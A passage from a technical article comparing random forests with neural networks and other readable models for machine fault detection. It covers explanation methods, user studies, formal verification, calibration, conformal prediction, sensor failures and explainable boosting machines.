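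Such a heatmap can be easier to check against physics than a forest's SHAP values. If a damaged outer race should knock 90 times a second, an engineer can look for a bright band at 90 hertz. A band at the mains frequency would suggest that the network had learned electrical interference. A forest with a column for vibration at the fault frequency would allow the same check, but one that relies on kurtosis would show only that something was knocking, not how often.

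Different heatmap methods can disagree, and there is no exact answer to compare them with. *Interpretable Fault Detection Approach With Deep Neural Networks to Industrial Applications* (2023) tested several methods on a ship's engine and on an assembly line for medical devices. For the assembly line, DeepLiftShap agreed best with expert knowledge, while Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and watches the output, did better on the numerical measures. Agreement with experts does not prove that a heatmap is faithful to the network, because the network may have reached its answer in a way that no expert would.

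### A crimping forest with a display for operators

*Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues, 2025) presents a forest whose explanations are designed specifically for factory operators. The process is crimping, which joins a wire to a metal terminal by squeezing the terminal around it. A sensor records the force during each stroke, and commercial monitors compare the force curve with limits that an expert has set. The researchers wanted a forest to replace those limits while still showing operators where a curve went wrong.

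The researchers made 1,617 crimps: 805 good ones, 515 with missing strands and 297 with insulation caught in the joint. Each curve had 500 points, each used as a feature. This works for a forest because the curves are aligned, so point 200 always falls at about the same stage of the stroke. After a random split, a forest of 150 trees was 95.9% accurate on 324 test curves. It raised false alarms on 6 of 161 good crimps and missed 4 of 163 faulty ones. The four missed crimps had only slight defects, and the existing commercial monitor had missed them too.

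Five hundred SHAP values, one for each point on the force curve, are no use to an operator. In one example, the nine most important points each contributed between 0.01 and 0.02, while the other 491 together contributed 0.66. The researchers therefore averaged the values within each of the four physical phases of a crimp and coloured the curve by those averages, in a display that also names the fault.

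They evaluated the explanations in two ways. For the quantitative test, they replaced or removed one, two or three phases in the data and retrained the forest each time, 42 times in all. For the qualitative test, two process experts rated how clearly each phase indicates a given fault, from 0 to 3. The table shows the results for missing strands, but the accuracies cover all classes.

| Phase | Points | Average SHAP value per point | Sum over the phase | Expert ratings | Accuracy with the phase set to zero |
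| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centring | 75 | 0.0008 | 0.06 | 0 and 0 | 94.8% |
| Rolling in | 75 | 0.0020 | 0.15 | 0 and 1 | 95.4% |
| Compression | 195 | 0.0017 | 0.33 | 3 and 3 | 86.1% |
| Springback | 155 | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 0 and 0 | 95.4% |

Hofmann and colleagues concluded from average Shapley values that rolling in was the most relevant phase for missing strands. But Shapley values are additive, so a phase's contribution is the sum of its values, and averaging understates the contribution of long phases. Measured by sums, compression contributed more than twice as much as any other phase, which agrees with both experts and the retraining test. A display that coloured the phases by their sums would therefore have been more accurate.

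Like any method of dropping and refitting, though, the retraining test does not measure how much the original forest relied on a phase.

Agreement was weaker for caught insulation. The experts rated rolling in at 3 and 2 and compression at 3 and 1, and gave the other phases nothing. The example display emphasised compression, followed by springback. Hofmann and colleagues considered the display and the experts to agree overall, but an operator following the colours would have looked at springback before rolling in.

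No one used the display in either evaluation. The experts rated labelled curves, so the study does not show whether operators would find faults faster or notice when the forest was wrong.

Operators may not know what to do even when a display is correct. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems that involve factory workers, argues that methods such as SHAP produce results that data scientists can interpret but operators can rarely act on. Its example is a fatigue monitor that identifies a worker's heart rate and chest movement as the main predictors but gives the scheduler no instruction. The crimping display gives operators more to act on, because someone who knows the process can link a phase to a likely cause.

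### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation is useful for safety if it helps people reject wrong outputs without making them doubt correct ones. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in two randomised experiments, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. All participants saw an AI's score for each image, and about half also saw a heatmap of the suspicious area. In the first experiment, 48 Siemens factory workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Hatherley and colleagues cited the second experiment in their defence of explanations.

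| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In both groups, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on defective and faultless cases) without slowing anyone down. The workers followed more of the AI's correct outputs and overruled more of its wrong ones. The radiologists became more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and they improved overall because it was usually right.

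The last row is based on very few images. The AI's accuracy implies that it made only five errors in each experiment, so a different five could have changed the result. The difference between the groups may also come from the task. A heatmap on a circuit board shows a worker a spot where a component is plainly present or missing, whereas a shadow on an X-ray remains ambiguous even after someone points it out.

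SHAP values for sensor readings are probably closer to the X-ray. A technician who learns that kurtosis contributed 0.3 to an alarm has nothing to inspect unless the explanation leads to a specific part.

The evidence on SHAP itself is less encouraging. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases were tabular data on risks such as fraud and bad loans, and the models were logistic regression and LightGBM. Participants saw the model's score, sometimes with a bar chart of Shapley values and reasons in words, and decided whether the case was risky.

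No version reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Three versions clearly raised confidence. The largest effect multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58, which would turn a 50% chance into 61%. The version that corresponds to interventional TreeSHAP multiplied them by only 1.11, which could be due to chance.

Participants were also far less accurate when the model's score was far from the truth. Some of these cases were no doubt hard for everyone, but the pattern is what we would expect if people followed the model even when it was wrong. The numerical measures researchers often use to rate explanations, including measures of faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people found clear or reassuring. A fidelity score like the one in the power-system study therefore can't replace a test with users.

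None of these experiments used a random forest or readings from a machine, and none compared explanations of a forest with explanations of a network. A plant could run such a comparison with its own operators. It would show some operators only the alarm and others the alarm with an explanation, and include several dozen of the detector's known errors, both missed faults and false alarms. It would record the share of wrong outputs that operators overrule and the share of correct ones that they follow, because operators' confidence could rise without either share changing.

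## Can a forest be verified, and what does it do with unfamiliar inputs?

Engineers can prove properties of a random forest if it is small or uses few features, but a typical forest of several hundred deep trees is probably too large for current tools. When an input lies outside the range of the training data, a forest repeats the output it gives at the edge of that range, without warning. Its vote fractions are not reliable probabilities. Calibration can largely correct them, but only for data similar to the calibration data.

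### Boxes and combinations of boxes

Formal verification proves that a model's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a region, while testing checks only the inputs somebody tried. A forest can be verified because each tree divides the inputs into a finite number of boxes and gives the same output everywhere inside a box.

For example, a forest of two trees might detect bearing faults from temperature and vibration. Each leaf gives the share of its training windows that were faulty. The forest averages the two trees' shares and raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.5.

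- Tree 1 gives 0.1 at 60 degrees or below and 0.8 above.
- Tree 2 tests whether the temperature exceeds 80 degrees. If it does not, the tree gives 0.1 for vibration up to 5 and 0.7 for anything higher. If it does, the tree gives 0.1 for vibration up to 2 and 0.9 for anything higher.

Two leaves in one tree and four in the other make eight combinations. Two of these are impossible, because no bearing is both below 60 degrees and above 80. Six remain:

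| Temperature | Vibration | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 or below | 5 or below | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 60 or below | Above 5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| 60 to 80 | 5 or below | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 60 to 80 | Above 5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Above 80 | 2 or below | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Above 80 | Above 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

Suppose the engineer wants an alarm whenever the bearing is above 85 degrees. Only the last two rows apply, and one of them scores 0.45, so the property fails. A bearing at 90 degrees with a vibration of 1 is a counterexample. Perhaps the training data included healthy pumps that had just stopped and were still hot. The engineer then has to decide whether the forest or the property is wrong. Testing would have missed this counterexample if the test set had no hot, stopped pumps.

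A forest of B trees of depth d can have up to 2^(dB) combinations of leaves, or about 10^75 for 25 trees of depth 10. Most are impossible because the trees test the same features, and verification tools try to avoid examining the combinations one by one. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) represents each leaf as a point and links leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A possible combination is a set with one leaf per tree in which every pair is linked. Checking pairs is enough because boxes with parallel sides share a common region if every two of them overlap.

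Another approach, used by the tool VoTE in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021), starts with a rough answer and refines it. VoTE would proceed as follows on the two-tree forest.

1. Take the whole region that the property covers, here every temperature above 85 degrees.
2. Find the lowest and highest output of each tree in that region. Tree 1 always gives 0.8 and Tree 2 gives between 0.1 and 0.9, so the forest's score lies between 0.45 and 0.85.
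3. Stop if that interval settles the matter. Here it does not, since it includes scores on both sides of 0.5.
4. Otherwise pick a tree, split the region along that tree's boxes and repeat. Splitting at a vibration of 2 gives a part where the score is exactly 0.45, which proves a violation.

### Forests in safety-critical applications

In *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom (of the aerospace company Saab) and Nadjm-Tehrani (of Linköping University) used an earlier tool to check forests that predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The forests had six inputs, including the vehicles' relative distance and rotation speeds. They checked for robustness, which meant that the classification of a test case had to stay correct when every input changed by less than 0.05, or about 5% of the range of most inputs.

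| Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Test cases proved robust | Time for 3,000 test cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 90.5% | 41.0% | 1 s |
| 25 | 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 449 s |
| 10 | 20 | 94.0% | 28.0% | 3 s |
| 25 | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 5,499 s |

Deeper trees made the forest more accurate but less robust. The largest forest classified 94.5% of the test cases correctly, but its answer stayed correct under every permitted change to the input in fewer than a third of the cases. Some of those changes may alter whether the vehicles collide, so not every failure is necessarily the forest's error.

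In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani sped up the search by exploring the smaller part of each split first, which helps expose impossible combinations early. This cut the time for the largest forest to 2,520 seconds. They then added 750,000 noisy copies of the training cases to make the forest more robust. Robustness rose only from 29.6% to 32.7%, and verification took 53,387 seconds, or nearly 15 hours, because the noisy data had produced trees with fewer short branches and so many more combinations.

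The number of features matters even more than the number of trees. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the same tools verified 25 trees of depth 20, but only for noise confined to a square of 5 by 5 pixels at a time. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tried to list every possible combination of leaves for the whole input space, they succeeded with four trees of depth 10 and gave up on five after 72 hours. With many features, trees seldom test the same one, so most combinations are possible. A vibration table with 36 features lies between these two cases.

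The 2021 study allowed noise in every pixel and limited the time to 60 seconds per image. Forests were much harder to verify than gradient-boosted trees of the same size. With 75 trees of depth 5, the boosted model took two seconds in total, while the forest took 7,860 seconds and left 84 images unsolved. The boosted trees were produced by CatBoost, which normally uses the same test across a whole level of a tree, so its trees are simpler than a forest's. But *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also found that forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees, and the time grew exponentially with model size.

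Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also checked 45 boosted-tree models against ten rules for an aircraft collision avoidance system. One rule limits the advice the system may give when the aircraft are far apart vertically. Each model had 200 trees of depth 10 and an accuracy above 95%. The researchers had removed every rule violation from the training data, but at least one model still broke four of the ten rules. Clean training data and high accuracy therefore do not ensure that a model follows a safety rule. Most checks took about a second per model, though one took ten minutes.

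### Rules from physics

An engineer can also specify properties based on physics, such as "a rise in temperature never lowers the fault score". In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) did this for models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The data covered 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, with four features. One of the four rules required that stronger shaking never lower the model's predicted risk, and another required it to predict no sliding where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.

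An XGBoost model with 82.5% accuracy broke all four rules. Two of the violations were in a region where the model predicted sliding, although it had only four training sites there and none of them had slid. In another counterexample, the model gave a 91% probability of sliding although groundwater was 5.65 metres deep. SHAP attributed less of that prediction to groundwater depth than to any other feature. This described the model accurately, but it would have given an engineer no reason to suspect a broken rule.

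Kumar then used a standard XGBoost option to make the predicted risk move in only one direction as each of three features increases. The model then satisfied the shaking rule but not the others, because a model can lower the risk steadily as groundwater gets deeper and still give too high a risk at 5 metres. To prove that the model satisfied the shaking rule, Kumar checked each tree separately. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum doesn't fall either. This took 0.6 seconds for 100 trees, compared with 480 seconds for checking the whole model at once. The same method works for a random forest, which averages its trees, although Kumar did not test one.

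The constraints reduced accuracy to 69.3%. None of the 33 models that Kumar trained both exceeded 80% accuracy and satisfied all the rules. Such a large drop suggests that the unconstrained models may have used shaking as a substitute for something missing from the table, such as soil type. Likewise, a fault detector that breaks a rule might need another sensor.

### Why large models are hard to verify

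Checking the robustness of a tree ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* proved that, for K trees with n leaves each and inputs with d features, an exact check takes time at most proportional to the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. With a fixed number of features, the second expression grows only as a power of the forest's size. But for 100 trees with 32 leaves each and six features, it is still about 7 × 10^22, so tools depend on real forests being easier to check than the worst case.

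Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, studied whether changing one chosen feature, with the others fixed, can flip the classification. They proved that deciding this is NP-hard even when each tree makes a single test. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up to a target. Suppose the list is 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Three trees each add their number to the output if their feature is on and nothing if it is off. A fourth tree adds −11.5 or −10.5, depending on the chosen feature. If only the features for 3 and 8 are on, the total is either −0.5 or +0.5, so the chosen feature flips the sign. This can happen only if some of the numbers add up to exactly 11. A fast method for checking sensitivity would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

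Varshney and colleagues' tool finished all 1,290 checks on XGBoost models, each within an hour, including checks on models with 800 trees of average depth four or five. Its ordinary counterexamples often combined readings that would never occur together. When the researchers steered the tool toward realistic ones, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest real data fell from 0.57 to 0.17.

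Networks are similarly hard to verify. Many use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which units are on, the network reduces to a simple linear formula, but n units can have up to 2^n on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Their tool Reluplex verified rules for aircraft collision avoidance on a network of 300 units. Tools have since improved greatly. The 2022 international verification competition included VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights, although the properties covered only narrowly limited changes to an image.

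These results do not show that a forest is always easier to verify. A network with five features and one layer of 16 ReLU units is small enough for the milling controller described earlier. Its units have at most 6,885 on-off patterns, and a computer can check them all. A forest of 500 unpruned trees on the same features could be much harder to verify. An engineer who needs a proof should choose a small model of either kind from the start.

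A proof also has to match the software that runs on the machine. VoTE uses 32-bit numbers and adds up the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees, as scikit-learn does. Another program might divide first, and the difference in rounding could push a score across the threshold.

### Temperatures outside the training range

Suppose the hottest window in the two-tree forest's training data was at 90 degrees. The forest's highest temperature cut-off is 80, so a bearing at 140 degrees gets the same score as one at 81 with the same vibration. This happens in every forest, because the learning algorithm places cut-offs between values in the training data, and raising an input further above its highest cut-off doesn't change the score.

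This is harmless if the score at the edge already raises an alarm and more heat only makes the fault more certain. A bearing at 140 degrees with a vibration of 3 scores 0.85, which raises an alarm. But with a vibration of 1 it scores 0.45, and no alarm sounds however hot it gets. The danger is greatest when healthy machines sometimes ran near the top of the range. If healthy bearings reached 90 degrees every summer and all the labelled faults were at lower temperatures, a forest may well learn to classify the hottest bearings as normal. It would then do the same for an overheated bearing.

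The outermost boxes of a forest extend without limit, so a verification tool can also cover extreme inputs. VoTE accepts infinite ranges, so an engineer could prove that an alarm sounds at every temperature above 85 degrees. Kumar instead limited the guarantees to the range of the data and treated anything beyond it as extrapolation. A wider proof is useful only if the engineer knows from physics what the output should be, since no training data can confirm it.

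Far from the training data, a ReLU network becomes more confident as the input moves further away, whether it is right or wrong, while a forest's confidence stays the same. This happens because the network's output, before the final conversion to a probability, changes linearly in that region. Suppose this output is 0.2 × (temperature − 80). The usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^(−output)), gives a fault probability of 0.88 at 90 degrees and 0.99999 at 140. If the network had learned the opposite slope from hot but healthy machines, the probability would be 0.12 at 90 degrees and less than 0.00001 at 140.

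The simplest protection for both models is a range check that flags any feature value outside the range seen in training. It needs two comparisons per feature and could run on a small chip. It does not catch unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a hot bearing on a pump that hardly vibrates.

### Votes and probabilities

A score is calibrated if it matches how often faults occur, so 80% of the windows with a score of 0.8 should be faulty. A forest's vote fraction instead measures how far its trees agree. Suppose 70% of the windows with certain readings are faulty. If every tree puts them in a large leaf and votes with the majority, all 500 trees vote "faulty" and the score is 1. Averaging the share of faulty windows in each tree's leaf would give about 0.7.

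The average vote can also be less extreme than it should be. If a window is certainly normal, the correct score is 0, but a few trees will probably have drawn misleading samples and vote "faulty". No tree can vote below 0 to balance them, so the average is too high. This matters under a cost rule like Scania's, where ten votes out of 500 are enough for an alarm, because a few stray votes can decide whether one is raised.

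Neither random forests nor deep networks have proved clearly better calibrated in tests. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that the small networks of the time were well calibrated without correction, and that random forests were among the best models after correction. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that newer, larger networks were often overconfident, but that a simple correction largely solved this. Neither study used data on machine faults.

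Tabular foundation models can be badly calibrated too. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, tested version 2 of TabPFN on artificial data with known true probabilities. In one series, the points lay around a warped circle, and the researchers made the task harder by adding noise, useless features and more warping. The average gap between the model's confidence and the true probability rose from 0.022 on the three easiest levels to 0.244 on the three hardest. They did not test a forest on the same data.

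To calibrate a model, the engineer compares its scores with the true labels on windows left out of training. If 110 of 200 windows with scores near 0.35 turn out to be faulty, the corrected probability for that score is 0.55. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, so it works with few faults but assumes that the curve has the right shape. Isotonic regression can fit any series of rising steps, so it is more flexible but needs more data.

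Both methods assume that future windows resemble the calibration windows and that faults are equally common in both. If half the calibration windows were faulty, a corrected score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that a window is faulty. In a plant where one window in 10,000 is faulty, the same evidence gives a fault probability of only about 0.09%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a probability. It works with any classifier:

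1. Set aside some labelled windows that the model was not trained on, say 99.
2. For each window, calculate 1 minus the model's score for the true label. A high value means that the model fitted that window badly.
3. For an error rate of at most 10%, sort these values and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.6.
4. For a new window, keep every label whose value is 0.6 or less.

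A new window with a fault score of 0.85 gets only the label "faulty", while one with a score of 0.5 gets both labels, and the software can ask a technician to check it. The set of labels contains the true one at least 90% of the time, even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, but a poor model produces more sets with both labels.

The guarantee assumes that the new window and the calibration windows are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Windows from a new machine or a new speed break this assumption, as do neighbouring windows from one recording.

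The guarantee is also an average over all windows. If one window in 10,000 is faulty, a detector could miss every fault and still be correct more than 90% of the time. The engineer should therefore calibrate on faulty cases separately. To guarantee 95% recall, the method then needs at least 19 independent faulty cases, whether the model is a forest or a network. The 18 faulty bearings that Vieira and colleagues used from the Case Western data would be one too few, so the method would have to keep the label "faulty" for every window.

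### Faults that were not in the training data

A classifier trained on normal operation and three kinds of fault has to give every input one of those four labels. If a new fault splits the trees' votes evenly, the engineer can treat the disagreement as a warning. But a new fault may fall into boxes that contain only normal windows, and then nearly every tree votes "normal". Disagreement can also come from normal operation, as it did in the milling study.

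A forest can also measure how similar two windows are by the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. A window that resembles no training window could be a new fault. This method fails for extreme values. A bearing at 140 degrees reaches the same leaves as one at 90 if its other readings are the same, so the two count as identical. The internal values of a ReLU network would usually differ between the two bearings, so a distance measure on those values could detect the difference. The network may still ignore a feature that did not help it separate the known faults.

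It is usually better to add a separate detector trained only on healthy data. An isolation forest splits such data at random and flags windows that it can separate from the rest with only a few splits. An autoencoder is another option, but the detector may not need to be complex. On the helicopter data, where every fault was new to the models, simple limits on the mean and standard deviation were enough.

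To compare how well a forest and a network recognise new faults, an engineer can leave one kind of fault out of training, count how often each model flags it, and repeat this for every kind. The engineer should set the alarm thresholds so that both models have the same false alarm rate on healthy machines. Otherwise the model that raises more alarms will look better at recognising new faults.

### Missing and failed sensors

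When a sensor stops sending data, the software still has to enter a value for it. A placeholder such as −999 is dangerous in a forest because it falls below every cut-off. In the two-tree forest, a bearing at 85 degrees with a vibration of 6 scores 0.85. If the vibration sensor fails and the software records −999, the score drops to 0.45 and the alarm stops. Replacing the missing value with the typical one from the training data has a similar effect if most of those data came from healthy machines.

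Some programs let each tree learn which branch to use when a value is missing, but this works only if the training data had missing values. If a feature had none, scikit-learn's trees send a missing value to the branch that received more training rows, which in most plants is the healthy one. An ordinary network cannot calculate with a missing value, so the engineer has to fill it in, and a placeholder such as −999 could push the output to either extreme.

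A related sensitivity check by Varshney and colleagues tests whether changing one feature can flip the classification. If it can, a single failed sensor may be able to hide a fault or cause a false alarm. When one sensor feeds several features, such as root mean square and kurtosis, the check must let them all change together. The tool can do this and was no slower with up to five features than with one.

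*Selective Cost-Aware Random Forests for Unreliable Data* describes forests that decline to answer when they are unsure. On credit-risk data with missing values, wrong labels and changed conditions, they reduced the cost of decisions by 11–15% while still answering 83–88% of cases. The values in that test were missing completely at random, but missing machine readings often are not. A damaged bearing can shake its sensor loose, so a missing reading may be a sign of the fault. The safest design raises a separate alarm when a sensor is lost, and uses a forest trained with some columns deliberately blanked so that it learns to use the remaining sensors.

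### Mistakes that cause no error message

Random forests are easy to use, but also easy to misuse without noticing. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (Meijer, Ohl and colleagues, 2026) studies "silent semantic faults", mistakes in code that make a model worse without causing a crash. It lists 11 kinds for random forests and presents a tool that finds them without running the code.

Their main example concerns an encoder, which turns categories into numbers. Suppose a valve can be closed, open or stuck, which the encoder numbers 0, 1 and 2. If the programmer refits the encoder on new data that contain no closed valves, "open" becomes 0 and "stuck" becomes 1. The forest then treats every open valve as closed, and the program runs without an error message.

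Meijer and colleagues applied the tool to programs shared on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Among 451 programs for which they had the data, 59% had at least one fault. Most of these faults were only a missing random seed, which makes results hard to reproduce. Excluding missing seeds, the share was 18%. In a larger group of 5,563 programs, which the tool checked without the data, it was 10%.

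These figures probably overstate the number of serious mistakes. Nearly half of the 160 faults other than missing seeds came from giving each tree too large a sample, which may matter little. Two reviewers checked a sample of the reports and judged about nine in ten correct overall. For reports of unequal data preparation, which include the encoder mistake, they judged only 60% correct. Competition programs may also differ from industrial ones.

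One of the tool's rules can be misleading for sensor data because it treats a non-random split between training and test data as a fault, although a detector for new machines needs a grouped split. The tool cannot yet detect leakage between related rows, but Meijer and colleagues plan to address this limitation.

Formal verification would not find the encoder mistake either, because the proof covers the trees and not the code that prepares their inputs. For example, a proof that the alarm sounds above 85 degrees does not guarantee a correct alarm if the software passes the temperature in the wrong unit. An engineer can guard against such mistakes by saving the fitted encoder with the forest and, before each software release, running a few stored raw recordings through the whole program to check that the scores have not changed.

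## Would another readable model serve better?

Another readable model is often a better choice than a random forest when people must understand each alarm. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is usually at least as accurate as a forest at telling two classes apart, and a person can check its arithmetic by hand. Short rule lists are even easier to read but tend to be less accurate. A forest still has an advantage when a fault depends on several features at once, and it remains useful as a baseline.

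### How an EBM adds up an alarm

An EBM gives each feature its own curve, which shows how much each value of that feature raises or lowers the score. The score is in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a fault. The software builds the curves by boosting:

1. Give every row the same starting score, the log odds of a fault in the training data.
2. Grow a very small tree that uses only the first feature to predict the remaining errors, and add a small fraction of its output to the score.
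3. Do the same with the second feature and so on to the last, then start again with the first. Continue for many rounds.
4. Add together all the trees that used the same feature. The result is one curve with steps in it.
5. Look for pairs of features that explain much of the error still left, and fit a two-way table for each pair in the same way.

Suppose 1% of the training windows were faulty, so the starting score is −4.6. A new window might then get the following contributions.

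| Part of the model | Value in this window | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting score | | −4.6 |
| Vibration curve | 6 | +3.0 |
| Temperature curve | 85 degrees | +1.4 |
| Shaft speed curve | 1,500 a minute | −0.2 |
| Table for vibration and temperature | 6 and 85 degrees | +0.8 |
| Total | | +0.4 |

A total of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or 60%, which raises an alarm if the threshold is 50%. Without the pair table, the total would be −0.4 and the probability 40%, so the alarm depended on heat and vibration occurring together.

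SHAP produces a similar list for a forest, but only after training and for one window at a time. The EBM adds up its listed contributions to calculate its score, and its curves show how it would treat any other window. An engineer can therefore find mistakes before the detector goes into use. For example, if healthy bearings ran hot every summer, the temperature curve may dip at high temperatures. The engineer can see the dip and flatten it by hand, whereas in a forest the same mistake would be spread over hundreds of trees.

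Curves are also easier to verify. If an EBM has no pair tables, its lowest possible score above 85 degrees is the sum of the lowest points of its curves, with the temperature curve restricted to that range. Pair tables complicate the check, because one feature can appear in several of them.

An EBM does not solve the problem of correlated sensors. If two thermometers sit on one housing, the model can split the effect of heat between their curves in any proportion, and one curve may even slope downwards while the other compensates. An EBM is also unreadable when there are too many features or the features have no meaning to the reader. Scania's truck data, for example, would produce 170 curves with coded names.

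### EBMs and forests in TabArena

On the 2025 version of TabArena, with both models tuned and ensembled, the EBM scored 1292 Elo points and the forest 1201, so the EBM should win about 63% of comparisons between them. With default settings, the EBM scored 1202, about the same as the tuned and ensembled forest and 202 points above the default forest. Erickson and colleagues note that a few EBM training runs exceeded the benchmark's one-hour limit, which slightly improved the EBM's results.

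The EBM's advantage was mostly on two-class tasks, and fault detection is usually one of these. The tuned and ensembled EBM had a higher average AUC than the forest on 23 of the 30 two-class datasets, though often by less than 0.01. The forest was ahead on 14 of the other 21 datasets, where the task was to predict a number or choose among three or more classes.

| Task | Measure | Forest, tuned and ensembled | EBM, default | EBM, tuned and ensembled |
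| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contaminated hazelnut spread | AUC (higher is better) | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | AUC (higher is better) | 0.938 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| Seismic bumps in a coal mine | AUC (higher is better) | 0.765 | 0.770 | 0.767 |
| Defects in software | AUC (higher is better) | 0.761 | 0.735 | 0.736 |
| Strength of concrete | Typical error (lower is better) | 5.11 | 4.44 | 4.37 |
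| Noise of an aerofoil | Typical error (lower is better) | 1.85 | 2.01 | 1.94 |
| Protein structure | Typical error (lower is better) | 3.47 | 4.24 | 4.23 |
| Phishing websites | Log-loss (lower is better) | 0.257 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

On some datasets, the EBM did much worse than the forest. Its typical error on the protein data, for example, was 22% higher. This is why the two models score almost equally on another TabArena measure, the average amount by which the best method reduces a model's error. That reduction is 14.4% relative to the EBM and 14.9% relative to the forest.

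The heavy losses probably occur because an EBM can only add up effects of one or two features. If a fault appears only when load, speed and temperature are all high, no sum of curves and pair tables can represent it exactly, while a tree can test all three in a row. An engineer who knows about such a combination can add it as a separate feature, and the EBM will then learn a curve for it.

### Averaging several EBMs

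Even the "default" EBM in TabArena combines the predictions of eight EBMs. As they do for most models, Erickson and colleagues split the training rows into eight parts and train eight copies, each on all but one part. The tuned and ensembled version also combines copies with different settings.

The combination is still readable if the software averages the scores in log odds, because the result is a single EBM whose curves are the averages of the original ones. It may have more pair tables, since the copies can have different pairs. If the software averages probabilities, as ensembles usually do, the averaged contributions no longer sum to the combined model's score. For example, two EBMs with scores of 0 and 4 give probabilities of 50% and 98%, which average to 74%, but the averaged curves would give a score of 2, or 88%.

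An engineer who wants a readable detector should therefore merge the curves before measuring the model's accuracy. The published scores are only a rough guide, because they do not come from a single set of curves. Averaging forests into a larger forest avoids this problem only because forests are unreadable anyway.

### Small trees and rule lists

The usual tree algorithm can fail badly because it never revises a test. Suppose a machine is faulty whenever exactly one of two valves is open, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree of depth 2 that tests both valves classifies every case correctly, but testing either valve alone leaves both branches half faulty, so no first test reduces the impurity.

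Optimising programs search over whole trees instead, typically minimising the share of training errors plus a penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf is worth including only if it corrects more than 1% of the rows. If only one row in 1,000 is faulty, the best tree with that penalty is a single leaf that always predicts "normal", so the engineer has to give faulty rows more weight. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) points out that finding an optimal tree is NP-complete, so the search is also slow in the worst case.

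A rule list is a tree with only one long branch, such as "if vibration is above 8, raise an alarm; otherwise, if temperature is above 90 and load is below half, raise an alarm; otherwise, do nothing." A technician can follow it without training but has to remember that each rule applies only to windows that no earlier rule matched.

Small trees are also unstable, and engineers who get new rules after every update may stop believing any of them.

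### Keeping the rules that recur

*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) uses a forest to find rules that stay the same when the data change. Two of the four authors worked for the research centre of Safran, which makes aircraft engines, and the method was meant for problems such as faulty castings.

1. Before growing any trees, divide each feature's values into ten equally large groups. Only the nine boundaries between the groups may serve as cut-offs.
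2. Grow a random forest under this restriction, typically with about ten times the usual 500 trees.
3. Treat every path from the top of a tree to any node as a rule. A rule gives one fault probability to rows that meet its conditions and another to all the rest.
4. Count the share of trees that contain each path, and keep the paths whose share exceeds a threshold.
5. Remove any rule that is only a combination of more frequent ones.
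6. To classify a new row, average the probabilities from the remaining rules.

Without the restriction in the first step, two trees would almost never split at exactly the same cut-off. "Vibration above 5.01" and "vibration above 5.02" would count as different paths, and almost no path would recur.

Bénard and colleagues tested SIRUS on SECOM, a table from a semiconductor production line with 1,567 items, 590 measurements and 104 failures. SIRUS kept six rules and reached an AUC of 0.70, almost the same as a random forest's 0.71. A pruned tree reached 0.52, hardly better than guessing. One of the six rules gives a failure probability of 4.15% if measurement 60 is below 5.51 and 16.6% otherwise.

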